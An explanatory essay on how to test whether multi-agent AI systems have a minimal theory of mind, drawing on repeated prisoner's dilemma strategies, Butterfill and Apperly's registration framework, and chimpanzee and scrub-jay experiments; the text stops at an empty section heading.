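# Minimal theory of mind in multi-agent AI: testing whether agents detect defection, cooperation and status

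## What the test asks, and the games it uses

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute internal states such as beliefs, goals or intentions to others, and to use them to predict or respond to what others do. Psychologists first studied it in apes and children. It now matters for software too, because organisations have begun to run several AI agents that pass work and messages to one another. Each agent does better if it can tell which of the others will cooperate, which will take advantage of it and which expect it to give way. For this, an agent may need only a minimal theory of mind, which tracks others through states simpler than beliefs and desires, but it is hard to find out whether an agent has even that.

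Suppose two agents each swap data with their own copy of the same partner. Everyone delivers for five rounds. In the sixth round the partner takes the data and sends nothing back, and in the seventh both agents stop sending. The first agent follows a behaviour rule, which maps observable cues or past actions to a response. Its rule is to send nothing if the partner sent nothing in the previous round. The second agent estimates what kind of partner it faces, and the missing delivery has changed its estimate from "returns favours" to "takes what it can get". The two agents' logs are identical up to this point, so a tester who has only the logs cannot tell which agent is following the rule.

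The two agents behave differently when something changes. A new partner might have a bad connection that loses one delivery in ten. The first agent retaliates for every loss, while the second can work out that the losses have nothing to do with how it treats the partner, and carry on cooperating. If the operator introduces a heavy fine for non-delivery, the second agent can use its estimate of the partner's aims to predict that even a selfish partner will now deliver, while the first has to wait for a delivery to arrive. If the partner cheats somebody else, the first agent's rule doesn't cover what it has seen. A designer could add entries for lost messages, fines and cheated bystanders, and a long enough list would imitate the second agent on any fixed set of cases, so a test needs careful design to exclude behaviour rules.

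The distinction matters in practice even when no agent is hostile. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) list "deficient theory of mind" as one of six ways a group of agents within one organisation can fail. They warn that coordination may be fragile if agents rely on memorised patterns of interaction and do not model one another. In their invented example, a retailer's forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for old games consoles and tells two other agents. The inventory agent places massive orders, assuming prices will not change, while the pricing agent raises prices by 250%. Each response would be sensible if the other agent did nothing, but together they leave the company with warehouses full of consoles that nobody will buy.

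In what follows, the focal agent is the one under test, and a partner is any other agent it deals with, friendly or not.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in a paper on whether chimpanzees have one. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a human actor struggling with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and then let her choose between photographs, one of which showed a solution.

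Premack and Woodruff saw that familiarity might explain a correct choice, since an animal that knows how such sequences usually end can pick the ending without attributing any purpose to the actor. They accepted that learned associations guide expectations in familiar situations, but argued that a theory has to generate them in novel ones. Testers therefore still have good reason to vary partners, payoffs and cues. Premack and Woodruff also set aside whether the chimpanzee's inferences were accurate, and it helps to separate attribution from accuracy when testing AI agents too. An agent that mistakes a clumsy partner for a hostile one has still attributed an internal state. AI research has kept the definition of theory of mind almost unchanged. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) defines it as the ability to attribute mental states to others and predict their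 behaviour.

The best-known test, the false-belief task, comes from child psychology. *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) used a version with two dolls, adapted from an earlier puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne moves it to her box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. Two control questions, about where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, check that the child followed the story and remembers it. The test works because Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the marble in the basket, a child could have answered correctly by pointing at the marble, without considering what Sally believed.

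Understanding beliefs is only part of theory of mind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also lists the understanding that people can want different things, be ignorant of something, or feel one emotion and display another. Tests of cooperation depend more on what a partner wants and tends to do than on what it believes, such as where it thinks the marble is, and researchers use games for these tests.

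### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard game is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an early version at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom can confess or stay silent. In its general form, two players each choose one of two moves at the same time, with no binding agreement. In each cell of the table below, the focal agent's payoff comes first.

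| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Focal agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Focal agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player cooperates by making the move that leaves the other player better off, whatever the other does, and defects by making the move that leaves itself better off, whatever the other does. Neither term implies goodwill or malice, so a program that picks moves by coin toss cooperates half the time.

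A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given what the partner is likely to do. If the focal agent believes that its partner will cooperate with probability *q*, cooperating earns 3*q* on average, and defecting earns 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*. Defecting earns 1 + *q* more, which is positive for every *q*, so it is the best response to any partner. If both players defect, they get 1 each, but they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only its own move.

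The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is nearly useless for detecting theory of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument for defecting requires only that a player know its own payoffs. An agent that tries only to maximize its own score will therefore defect whether it has a perfect model of its partner or none.

Repetition changes this, because a move can now reward or punish what the partner did before. But the players must not know in advance how many rounds there will be. If both know which round is last, they will defect in it because no later round can reward or punish them. The round before it then has no influence on the last one, so they will defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists usually avoid this by letting the game continue after each round with a fixed probability. Steady cooperation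 must also give a higher payoff than taking turns at exploiting each other, which it does here, with 3 a round against an average of 2.5.

### Stock strategies

Five simple strategies appear repeatedly as partners. The last two columns of the table give the focal agent's expected total against each one when the chance of another round is 0.9, which gives an average of ten rounds.

| Partner's strategy | What it does | Focal agent always cooperates | Focal agent always defects |
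|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates regardless of history | 30 | 50 |
| Always defect | Defects regardless of history | 0 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move | 30 | 14 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for ever | 30 | 14 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperates first, repeats its move after a payoff of 5 or 3, switches after 1 or 0 | 30 | 31 |

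Tit-for-tat became famous through the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. Win-stay lose-shift is also called Pavlov, the name Nowak and Sigmund (1993) used in *Nature*.

The best response now depends on the partner. The focal agent should keep cooperating against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, but defect throughout against either unconditional strategy, since nothing it does will change that partner's behaviour. Win-stay lose-shift responds to constant defection by alternating between cooperation and defection, so a constant defector collects 5, then 1, then 5 again, and scores slightly more than a cooperator.

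An agent that can identify its partner can therefore earn more than one that treats all partners alike. But four of the five strategies cooperate every round with an agent that never defects, so that agent can't tell them apart. To distinguish them, it has to defect at least once, and against grim trigger a single defection ends cooperation permanently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tournament program, Adaptive Pavlov, whose designer faced this trade-off. The program plays tit-for-tat for six rounds, uses the replies to classify its opponent, and then plays the best answer it has for that class. This cautious opening avoids provoking grim trigger, but it also keeps the program from discovering that an opponent is an unconditional cooperator it could exploit. Whether a class label in the program's memory counts as an internal state attributed to the opponent, or is only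 one more step in a complicated rule, depends on what a minimal theory of mind contains.

Tit-for-tat can score well with a simple rule. It earns the full 30 points against a copy of itself and 9 of the 10 available against a constant defector, where it loses only the first round. If a test used only those two partners, it would be hard to distinguish an agent that is good at judging character from one that copies its partner's last move.

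### Actions, dispositions and status

In its least demanding sense, "detecting defection" means registering a single action, such as a partner's defection in round six. Most games record each move, so an agent can do this without inferring anything about the partner.

A disposition is a partner's lasting tendency to cooperate, defect or reciprocate. An agent has to infer it, because the same action can come from different dispositions. Suppose the focal agent defects once by accident and cooperates from then on. Tit-for-tat punishes it for one round and returns to cooperation. Grim trigger defects permanently. Win-stay lose-shift also keeps defecting, because each defection against a cooperator earns it 5 and it repeats whatever earned 5. The last two now produce identical runs of defections. But if the focal agent defects once more, win-stay lose-shift's payoff drops to 1 and it switches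 back to cooperating, while grim trigger keeps defecting. An agent that has only counted defections has no reason to try that move, unlike one that has worked out which partner it faces.

Status here means social rank, or who yields to whom, not whether a process is running or has crashed. Rank is a relation between agents, so an agent can stand above one partner and below another. It is separate from disposition, since a high-ranking agent may be generous or greedy. It also differs from a formal role. A designer can make one agent the coordinator and let it assign tasks, but if the others routinely override it when they want the same resource, its status is low. The prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of status because both players have the same moves and payoffs, and nothing in the rules makes one of them give way. A better test is a contest over something that only one agent can have, in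 which the weaker agent does better by yielding than by fighting and losing.

### Reinforcement-learning agents and language-model agents

Reid and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that observes and acts in an environment, often to pursue a specified goal. Two kinds of agent matter for these tests, and they need different precautions.

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the mapping from what it observes to what it does) so that rewarding actions become more likely. An agent trained only inside a game has no knowledge from outside that game. The tester can often list every partner it trained with, and so can choose one that is new to it. Such an agent usually has no language, so the evidence has to come from its moves or its internal workings.

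A language-model agent consists of a large language model (a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next) and software that lets it use tools, exchange messages and store memories. The tester can give it the rules in plain English and ask what it expects its partner to do. But the model's training text very probably included descriptions of the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a Google Scholar search for "prisoner's dilemma" in 2025 returned 62,000 results, and the Sally and Anne story is a standard textbook example. A model can name tit-for-tat because it recognises the example, and then fail to use that answer when choosing its own move. Reid and colleagues add a difficulty specific to these agents, which is that the model processes its stored memories afresh at each interaction, so its picture of a partner may shift from one meeting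 to the next even if the partner has not changed.

The two kinds overlap, since developers often further train language models with reinforcement learning to make them better agents. Testers of these systems have to consider both the text the model was trained on and the partners it trained with.

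## What a minimal theory of mind contains

Adaptive Pavlov assigns a label to its opponent. Whether that label amounts to a minimal theory of mind depends on the least an agent must represent about others to have one. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly gave the most detailed answer in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (2013). They asked what someone could represent to keep track of other people's perceptions and beliefs, within limits, without representing perceptions or beliefs as such.

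"How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind" uses an analogy with toxic food. Someone who has never heard of toxins can avoid most toxic food by avoiding foul smells. That person tracks toxicity by representing odour, and will miss toxins that have no smell. The question is whether an agent can similarly track beliefs by representing something simpler that usually accompanies them.

Butterfill and Apperly separate theory of mind abilities from theory of mind cognition. An ability counts as a theory of mind ability if it exists partly because using it brings benefits that depend on facts about other minds. Their example is a thief who steals only when nobody's eyes are in view. She escapes detection because people whose eyes she can't see usually can't see her, but she may be representing only eyes. Theory of mind cognition requires representing mental states. Its full-blown form involves representing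 propositional attitudes, such as the belief that the marble is in the basket, and using them to explain why people act as they do. A trading agent that retaliates by rule could have a theory of mind ability without representing mental states, if training preserved the rule because it works on partners that want future trades.

Full-blown theory of mind is demanding because beliefs can have any content, can nest inside one another, and interact in ways that no list of rules captures. Yet human adults sometimes track beliefs without meaning to. In one experiment that Butterfill and Apperly cite, adults took longer to locate a ball when an onlooker had a false belief about where it was, even though the onlooker was irrelevant to the task. But in others, people needed extra time to answer an unexpected question about somebody's belief, which suggests that they had not already worked it out.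 Adults may therefore have a way of tracking beliefs that takes little effort, as well as a more demanding one.

### Four principles and a hidden banana

The construction begins with an observer who can represent only bodily movements, and adds one principle at a time. One example can show what each principle contributes. A dominant chimpanzee and a subordinate one face an enclosure with a barrier on the left and another on the right. The dominant takes any food it finds, so the subordinate eats only if it reaches the food unopposed. The dominant watches an experimenter put a banana behind the left barrier. A door then blocks the dominant's view while the experimenter moves the banana behind the right barrier. The subordinate sees both placements.

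The first principle is that bodily movements form units directed to goals, where a goal is an outcome that the movements have the function of bringing about. On the simplest reading of "function", movements of this type have brought about the outcome in the past, and these movements are occurring partly for that reason. The subordinate can treat the dominant's walking, reaching and grasping as a single action aimed at getting food, without attributing an intention to the dominant, but it can't yet tell whether this particular banana is at risk.

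The second principle is that an agent cannot direct an action at an object it has not encountered. An agent *encounters* an object when the object is in its *field*, the set of objects that are close enough, well enough lit and unobstructed enough for it to perceive, given its posture and, in some species, the direction of its eyes. Encountering stands in for seeing, but it is only a relation between an agent and an object, and leaves out illusions and how things look. Here the dominant has encountered the banana, so the subordinate cannot use the second principle to conclude that the banana is safe. It could have done so if the door had blocked the dominant's view from the start.

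The third principle introduces *registration*. An individual registers an object at a location if it most recently encountered the object there, and the registration is correct if the object is still there. An agent must register an object correctly to succeed in an action on it. The dominant registers the banana on the left, but the banana is on the right, so the subordinate can expect the dominant to fail. The subordinate can also infer a correct registration from a successful action. If the dominant walked straight to the right barrier and took the banana, the subordinate could infer that it had registered the banana there, perhaps through a gap in the door. Where principles conflict, the later one overrides the earlier, so an observer can attribute a registration without having seen the encounter behind it.

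The subordinate needs the fourth principle to predict where the dominant will go. Under this principle, an agent acts as if an object were where the agent registers it, so the dominant will go left. Registration is now a cause of action as well as a condition of success, and can stand in for false belief. The principle also correctly predicts that, in the false-belief task, Sally will look in her basket, because she registers the marble there.

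The table gives the subordinate's predictions in this case and two variants of it. In all three the banana ends up on the right.

| What the dominant saw | Principles 1 and 2 | Adding principle 3 | Adding principle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The banana in its final place | It can go for the banana | It can succeed | It will go right |
| Nothing | It cannot go for the banana | It cannot succeed | No prediction of a place |
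| The banana on the left, but not the move | It can go for the banana | It will fail | It will go left |

Brian Hare and colleagues had tested real chimpanzees in similar conditions. Butterfill and Apperly claim only that an animal that reasoned in this way could behave as those chimpanzees did, not that chimpanzees actually reason in this way.

*How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* promises five principles but gives four. Spaulding, in *Commentary on “How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind”*, looked for a fifth and found only some suggested extensions. Michael and Christensen (2016), in *Flexible Goal Attribution in Early Mindreading*, also list four.

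### Registration as an intervening variable

Some definitions of theory of mind require metarepresentation, or representing other representations. Butterfill and Apperly accept that their construction would fail that test, because they treat goals, encounterings and registrations as outcomes or relations. They instead use a criterion from the psychologist Andrew Whiten. An observer has a theory of mind if it attributes states that intervene between what happens to an agent and what the agent does, and that play some of the roles of mental states. Only the complete construction, which includes the fourth principle, meets this criterion.

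An intervening variable reduces the number of links an agent needs between cues and responses. Suppose five different cues can show the subordinate where the dominant last encountered the banana, and the subordinate has four possible responses, such as waiting or taking another route. Linking every cue directly to every response would take 20 rules (5 × 4). With registration as the intervening variable, the subordinate needs only nine links, five from the cues to registration and four from registration to the responses. A sixth cue then needs one new link instead of four to be available to every response.

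Butterfill later withdrew part of the argument. In Brains' *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly*, a 2013 discussion on a philosophy blog, Tadeusz Zawidzki objected that not every factor an observer can use to predict or manipulate behaviour is mental. Butterfill agreed, citing what an animal has eaten as an example, and said the paper had been wrong to treat Whiten's criterion as sufficient. Similarly, an agent in the data-swapping example might infer a bad connection from late replies and error codes, then use that inference to decide what to resend and how long to wait. The bad connection would be an intervening variable, but it would have nothing to do with the partner's mind. Registration has a better claim to being mental, because it can be incorrect and it combines with goals to produce action, as belief does. Butterfill also conceded that a state with conditions for being correct may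 well be a representation, which the paper had denied.

### Signature limits

An agent that tracks beliefs only through registration will fail in predictable ways, which Butterfill and Apperly call signature limits. Their main example is identity. Mitch believes that Charly is in Baltimore but doesn't know that Charly is Samantha, so it doesn't follow that he believes Samantha is in Baltimore. Registration, however, relates Mitch to the woman herself, whatever he calls her. If he registers Charly in Baltimore, he registers Samantha in Baltimore, just as anyone standing to the left of Charly is standing to the left of Samantha. An observer with only a minimal theory of mind therefore can't understand why Mitch keeps searching for Samantha.

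Butterfill and Apperly designed an experiment to test infants for this limit. It uses a puppet that looks like one character from one side and a different character from the other. A screen divides a table, with the infant on one side and an adult on the other. The puppet comes out and shows the adult one face, then goes back to the infant's side and turns round, so the infant learns that it has two faces. It comes out again, shows the adult the other face and leaves for good. The adult has reason to think that another puppet is still behind the screen, and reaches for it. The reach should surprise an infant who can represent only registrations, but not one who can attribute a mistake about identity.

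There is some evidence for the limit, though Butterfill and Apperly (2016) say there is little of it. In *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?*, they cite one study of three-year-olds and another of adults in which participants' eye movements reflected someone's false belief about whether an object existed, but not a false belief about which object it was.

Failing an identity test does not prove that an agent has only a minimal theory of mind. It might have a full one but too little memory to use it, or it might not understand the question. Hannes Rakoczy, another participant in the symposium, and his colleagues had found that younger children fail to track false beliefs about identity, and one worry was that the children did not understand identity at all. Butterfill replied on Brains that even 14-month-olds understand enough about it. To control for memory and comprehension,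 testers can pair each question about belief with an equally difficult one that does not involve belief.

In *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly*, Zawidzki argued that an observer could pass the puppet test without attributing a belief about identity. An infant might see the two faces as two objects stuck together, and assume the adult has failed to register that they always move together. The 2013 paper allows registration to cover properties other than location, and the more properties it covers, the easier it is to redescribe a mistake about identity as a mistake about a property. I see no way around this except to limit in advance which properties registration can cover.

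 A tester therefore has to decide before the experiment which properties a minimal observer could register, and choose a mistake that falls outside them.

### Objections to the middle ground

Spaulding's main objection was that someone who explains social behaviour by rules alone could accept all the principles. The behaviour rule "People look for objects where they last left them", for example, also connects an agent, an object and a place. Butterfill and Apperly (2013) responded to the symposium's critics in *Replies to Three Commentaries*. The argument, as Butterfill summarised it on Brains, is that the observer treats registration as distinct from both the encounter that causes it and the action it causes.

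That reply shows that the two hypotheses differ in meaning, but not that an experiment could tell them apart. In the same discussion, the philosopher Cameron Buckner noted that an observer can work out registrations from visible cues, so a sceptic can always say that the observer represents only the cues. Buckner proposed looking at learning, because an observer that represents something beyond its current cues should be able to learn to use new cues as signs of the same state, and no fixed set of cues explains that ability. This is the most useful suggestion in the exchange for anyone testing software, because a tester can invent a cue that the agent has never encountered.

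Zawidzki also questioned the distinction between tracking a mental state and representing it as such. On the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory, an inner state represents whatever it must track to serve the organism's needs. A creature that evolved to avoid foul smells because they accompany toxins would therefore represent toxicity, and the distinction would disappear or become a matter of degree.

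A minimal theory of mind that requires concepts of mental states and inferences about them is hardly minimal, but one that requires neither may just be behaviour reading. One possible reply, following Millikan, is that an observer can represent and respond to others' mental states without having concepts of them. Butterfill told Spaulding that it doesn't matter much whether registration is strictly a mental state. That seems right for testing, since researchers can use new cues to distinguish two mechanisms even if they disagree about what to call them.

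Michael and Christensen raised a problem that matters more for cooperation. An observer can use the fourth principle to make a prediction only after identifying the agent's goal, and the first principle doesn't explain how to do that. Someone reaching for a tap probably wants to turn it on if it is off, and off if it is running. Nothing in Sally's movements when she comes back into the room shows that she wants the marble. Michael and Christensen argued that observers have to link goals to particular agents and their preferences, as infants seem to do. Infants who have watched a person repeatedly choose one of two toys expect that person to choose it again, but nine- and twelve-month-olds in one experiment did not expect a second person to make the same choice.

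Butterfill and Apperly replied with a sketch of a minimal preference. Their relation *prefers* links an agent, a pair of outcomes and a probability. The probability rises when the agent could pursue either outcome and pursues the first. Once it is high enough, the observer expects the agent not to pursue the second outcome when both are possible. They did not specify how much the probability should rise or what counts as high enough.

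### What an artificial agent would have to store

Butterfill and Apperly's 2013 construction concerns objects and locations, so it has to be extended to cover cooperation and rank. They suggested that it could include a stand-in for desire alongside registration. Brozzo, in *Ascribing Proto-Intentions*, has since developed a minimal account of how observers attribute something like intentions.

The preference relation is a natural starting point for representing disposition. For each partner, the focal agent could store the probability that the partner will act for an outcome that benefits both of them when it could act for one that benefits only itself. To represent reciprocity, the focal agent needs two such probabilities, one for when it has just cooperated and one for when it has just defected. Both are high for an unconditional cooperator and low for an unconditional defector, while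 for tit-for-tat the first is high and the second is low. Recognizing grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift requires a longer record, because these strategies depend on more than the focal agent's last move.

The data-swapping example shows how updating might work. Suppose the focal agent starts with a probability of 0.8 that its partner returns favours and 0.2 that it exploits others. A partner that returns favours fails to deliver one time in ten, because of its connection, and an exploiter fails nine times in ten. After one missing delivery, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the partner returns favours as

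(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

A second missing delivery would lower the estimate to about 0.05, while a successful one would bring it back to 0.8. But if the network log shows that the line was down, the estimate should not change, because neither kind of partner could have delivered. The preference relation likewise counts a choice as evidence only if the agent could have acted otherwise.

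An agent that did only this would have good statistics about deliveries, but it could not anticipate the effect of a fine for non-delivery. To do that, its estimate must also cover the outcomes the partner pursues. The same estimate must draw on several kinds of cue and guide several kinds of response. The table sets out one possible specification.

| | Disposition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent stores | How likely each partner is to act for joint benefit, given how others treat it | How likely each agent is to yield to each other agent over something both want |
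| Cues that update it | Moves in games, broken promises, treatment of third parties | Who withdraws or waits, and who wins contests between other agents |
| Responses it guides | Whether to cooperate, share information or choose another partner | Whether to compete or yield, when to make a request, whom to seek as an ally |
| Sources of error | Lost messages, good behaviour intended to win trust, a change in the partner | An agent that gave way because it did not want the resource, an unseen ally, a more recent contest |

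The label Adaptive Pavlov gives an opponent does not meet this specification. The program bases the label on only one kind of cue, the opponent's moves in the game, and uses it to guide only one kind of response, its moves against that opponent.

Dispositions also differ from registrations in that they can't be correct or incorrect. When the dominant chimpanzee registers the banana in the wrong place, it is mistaken, and the subordinate can represent that mistake. When the focal agent tracks another agent's tendency to defect, only the focal agent's estimate can be wrong. Tracking dispositions is therefore closer to tracking desires than to passing a false-belief task, and an agent might do it well without understanding false belief.

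Some situations require both. If a partner sends data to an address that the focal agent no longer uses, the partner looks like a defector. If the focal agent also tracks registration, it can infer that the partner registers it at the old address and is trying to cooperate. Butterfill and Apperly give a similar example of a caterpillar that prefers cheese to apples but is wrong about where each is. An observer who combines the two should expect the caterpillar to head for where it registers the cheese.

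Status needs the same care, because an agent can keep a list of who beat whom without representing anyone's mind. The list becomes relevant to theory of mind when the focal agent uses it to estimate how ready each agent is to yield, which depends on what that agent has seen. If B was away when C defeated A, B may keep deferring to A because its belief about rank is out of date, like the belief about location in the moved-banana example.

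A program built to this specification would have signature limits too. In reply to a question about robots on Brains, one participant expected such limits to result from the simplifications that make the program workable. They are likely to appear when a partner has two usernames. If the focal agent knows that both names belong to one partner and stores relations only to that partner, it will struggle to predict that a third agent will trust one name and avoid the other.

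Storing the right variable does not guarantee that an agent will use it well. In *Mindreading is an Asynchronous Joint Activity*, Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2025) argue that having the concepts and rules of theory of mind does not make someone skilled at using them, just as owning a chef's knife does not make someone a chef. They also argue that a few observations never settle what someone thinks, so people fill the gaps with background assumptions, and success means choosing mental states that others recognise as plausible. Judging success is easier for testers who write the partner's program, because the program determines how the partner will behave and they can check the focal agent's estimate against it. They lose that advantage when the partner is itself a language model.

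### Whether the agent needs an explicit model

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper on theory of mind benchmarks for language models, that an agent can have theory of mind without an explicit model of its partner. They distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own actions to them, and want AI research to focus on the functional kind. In their view, requiring a model would make sense only if some behaviour were impossible without one. They argue that reinforcement learning has no such behaviour, because model-free methods, which learn directly which actions bring reward, can express the same policies as model-based methods, which also learn to predict what will happen.

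Butterfill and Apperly accept something close to this premise. They imagine a demon that knows everyone's complete behavioural history and all the regularities in it, and can predict what people will do without any theory of mind. But the demon has unlimited resources, and a real agent has to learn from limited experience. Even if two methods can express the same policy, training may not produce it with both, and they may not work equally well with a partner, a fine or a cue that was absent from training. An agent that already has the right intervening variable has less to learn when it meets any of these.

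A minimal theory of mind does not require an explicit model either, which narrows the disagreement. The four principles describe what an observer computes, and Butterfill and Apperly thought observers were unlikely to represent the principles explicitly. If a model-free agent's network developed a single state that functioned as a disposition estimate, the agent could have a minimal theory of mind even though nobody had designed it to model its partners.

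The standard that Riemer and colleagues propose is the sensible one for an operator who wants agents to earn well with the partners they will actually meet. But it is too weak to establish a minimal theory of mind, since tit-for-tat, which remembers only one move, plays a best response to a copy of itself.

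## Designing a test that a behaviour rule cannot pass

An agent that attributes a belief or an intention to a partner must infer it from visible cues, such as what the partner did and what was in front of it at the time. A behaviour rule could link the same cues directly to the partner's next move, so any evidence that the agent inferred a mental state is also evidence that it followed such a rule. In the early 2000s, the psychologists Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk raised this objection to chimpanzee experiments. Philosophers, among them Robert Lurz, call it the logical problem.

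Roche, in *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection*, gives the example of a child who correctly predicts that her dog will run after a bone. She may observe that the dog's eyes are open and that nothing stands between it and the bone, conclude that the dog sees the bone, and expect a dog that sees a bone to chase it. Or she may make the same observations and expect any dog with open eyes and a clear line to a bone to chase it, without thinking about what the dog sees. Roche calls this second explanation the *complementary* behaviour-reading hypothesis, because it uses exactly the cues on which the child would have based her judgement about seeing. Rules that use other cues are easier to detect. If the child expected the dog to run wherever it ran yesterday, her prediction would be wrong once the bone was moved.

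Suppose an agent computes a mental state *m* = *f*(*s*) from cues *s*, then predicts the behaviour *b* = *g*(*m*). The complementary rule *h*(*s*) = *g*(*f*(*s*)) gives the same prediction for every *s*, so more trials of the same kind cannot distinguish the two. A new cue for *m* might, because an agent that uses *m* needs only one new link, from the cue to *m*, before the cue can guide all its predictions, as with registration.

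Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, argues that the logical problem is only a version of a general sceptical puzzle, the theoretician's dilemma. Whenever a theory explains observations through something unobserved, a sceptic can replace it with a list that links the observations directly. Physicists are not expected to rule out every such list before they talk about electrons.

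Halina describes how comparative psychologists use two methods from John Stuart Mill. Under the method of difference, they change what another animal can see, keep everything else as constant as they can, and check whether the subject responds. But they cannot change what an animal sees without also changing something visible, such as the direction of its head or the position of a door. So they also use the method of agreement, in which they produce the same state of seeing in many different ways and check that the subject treats them all alike. A behaviour rule can still fit the results, but it gets longer with every new situation. The same standard seems right for software. A tester can't exclude every possible rule, but can exclude the ones the agent might plausibly have learned, provided someone writes them down.

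### Competitive feeding

The hidden banana was a simplified case of competitive feeding, in which two animals of different rank compete for food. *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001) reports three such experiments, two of them with a single piece of food. A subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of a room while an experimenter put food on the subordinate's side of an opaque barrier. The subordinate could see the food throughout, but the dominant could see it only while the experimenter was handling it, and only if its own door was partly open.

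The first experiment used nine chimpanzees. In some trials the dominant saw the experimenter hide the food, in some it did not, and in others it saw the hiding but missed a later move to another barrier. The second experiment used eight chimpanzees. One dominant watched the hiding, and then either that animal or one that had seen nothing came out to compete. Subordinates were more likely to approach the food if the dominant had not seen where it was (summarised in Hare, 2006).

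The procedure ruled out one obvious rule, "avoid whatever food the dominant is walking towards". An earlier paper from the same group, *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, had acknowledged that some subordinates might have done just this. *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021) describes the later experiments, in which the dominant's door opened only when the subordinate touched the floor of the middle room, or after 30 seconds. The subordinate could therefore choose before the dominant showed where it was heading. Call (2001) describes another control, a transparent barrier that hid nothing from the dominant, which guards against the rule "go for food next to a barrier".

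These controls do not rule out the complementary rule, which might be "Leave food alone if this dominant was facing it, with nothing in between, when somebody last moved it." The rule covers cases where the dominant saw nothing or missed the move. Because it refers to one particular animal, it also covers a change of competitor.

A failed test is also hard to interpret. Braeuer, Call and Tomasello, in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, found that subordinate chimpanzees preferred hidden food in some competitions, but that the space in which they competed was critical. They suggest that the space affects how intense the competition is, and so which strategy a chimpanzee uses. Similarly, an AI agent that ignores a partner's knowledge may be unable to track it, or may have learned that using it doesn't help in that game.

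### Scrub-jays and a simulated bird

Western scrub-jays bury food and return for it later. If another bird watched them bury it, they often dig it up once they are alone and hide it somewhere else. They move more food after a dominant bird has watched than after a subordinate one, and they seem to move more of the food they hid close to the onlooker. The jay seems to realise that the onlooker knows where the food is. A separate rule could explain each pattern, but some of these rules would be hard to learn. To discover that caches near an onlooker are risky, a jay would have to remember how far each one was from the onlooker and relate those distances to later thefts.

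van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, produced all three patterns with a simulated bird that has only one learned social rule, a preference for caching far from other birds. The rest comes from stress and bad memory:

1. An onlooker makes the bird stressed, and a dominant onlooker makes it more so. Stress makes it cache and re-cache more, so it moves its worms about while the onlooker is still there.
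2. Hours later, the bird remembers caching in many more places than actually hold worms. It searches empty places and finds nothing.
3. Each failure adds to its stress, which makes it re-cache again.

The virtual bird re-caches more from the tray near the onlooker because it put fewer worms there and so fails there more often. It does not remember whether anyone was watching. In simulations with seven and nine birds, as in the original experiments, the virtual birds re-cached significantly more after caching in view of another bird, and more when that onlooker was dominant than when it was subordinate. van der Vaart and colleagues chose the model's three adjustable parameters to match the real birds, so the good fit is weak evidence that jays work this way. They claim only that the birds' behaviour in these experiments does not require reasoning about minds.

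This rival is much more useful to an experimenter than a complementary rule because it relies on different causes and so can turn out to be wrong. If it is right, jays should re-cache more during the original caching session when another bird is watching, but later they should start re-caching only after several failed searches. They should also re-cache more from emptier trays, and any stress should increase re-caching, whether or not another bird caused it.

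Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested the last of these predictions with eight jays. They let the birds cache, secretly removed everything from the tray (an average of about 14 peanuts per bird), and then offered 40 new peanuts. The jays cached no more than they did after a session with nothing to cache. They had evidently noticed the theft, since they put a smaller share of the new peanuts in the robbed tray.

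In another experiment, the same jays hid peanut halves in one tray during two sessions, one in view of a cage partner and one in private. Marks on the peanuts showed which session each came from. When the birds were later alone, they removed a larger share of the peanuts hidden in view than of those hidden in private. General stress should have affected all the peanuts equally. Because the birds were alone, the sight of an onlooker could not have revived a memory of stress, a possibility van der Vaart and colleagues had suggested.

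Eight birds are too few to exclude a small effect of stress, and Thom and Clayton did not count how often the jays moved each item in the original session. Still, the stress model as published has difficulty explaining the results for the marked peanuts, while the complementary rule, "move whatever you hid while another bird was facing you", explains them easily.

### The goggles test

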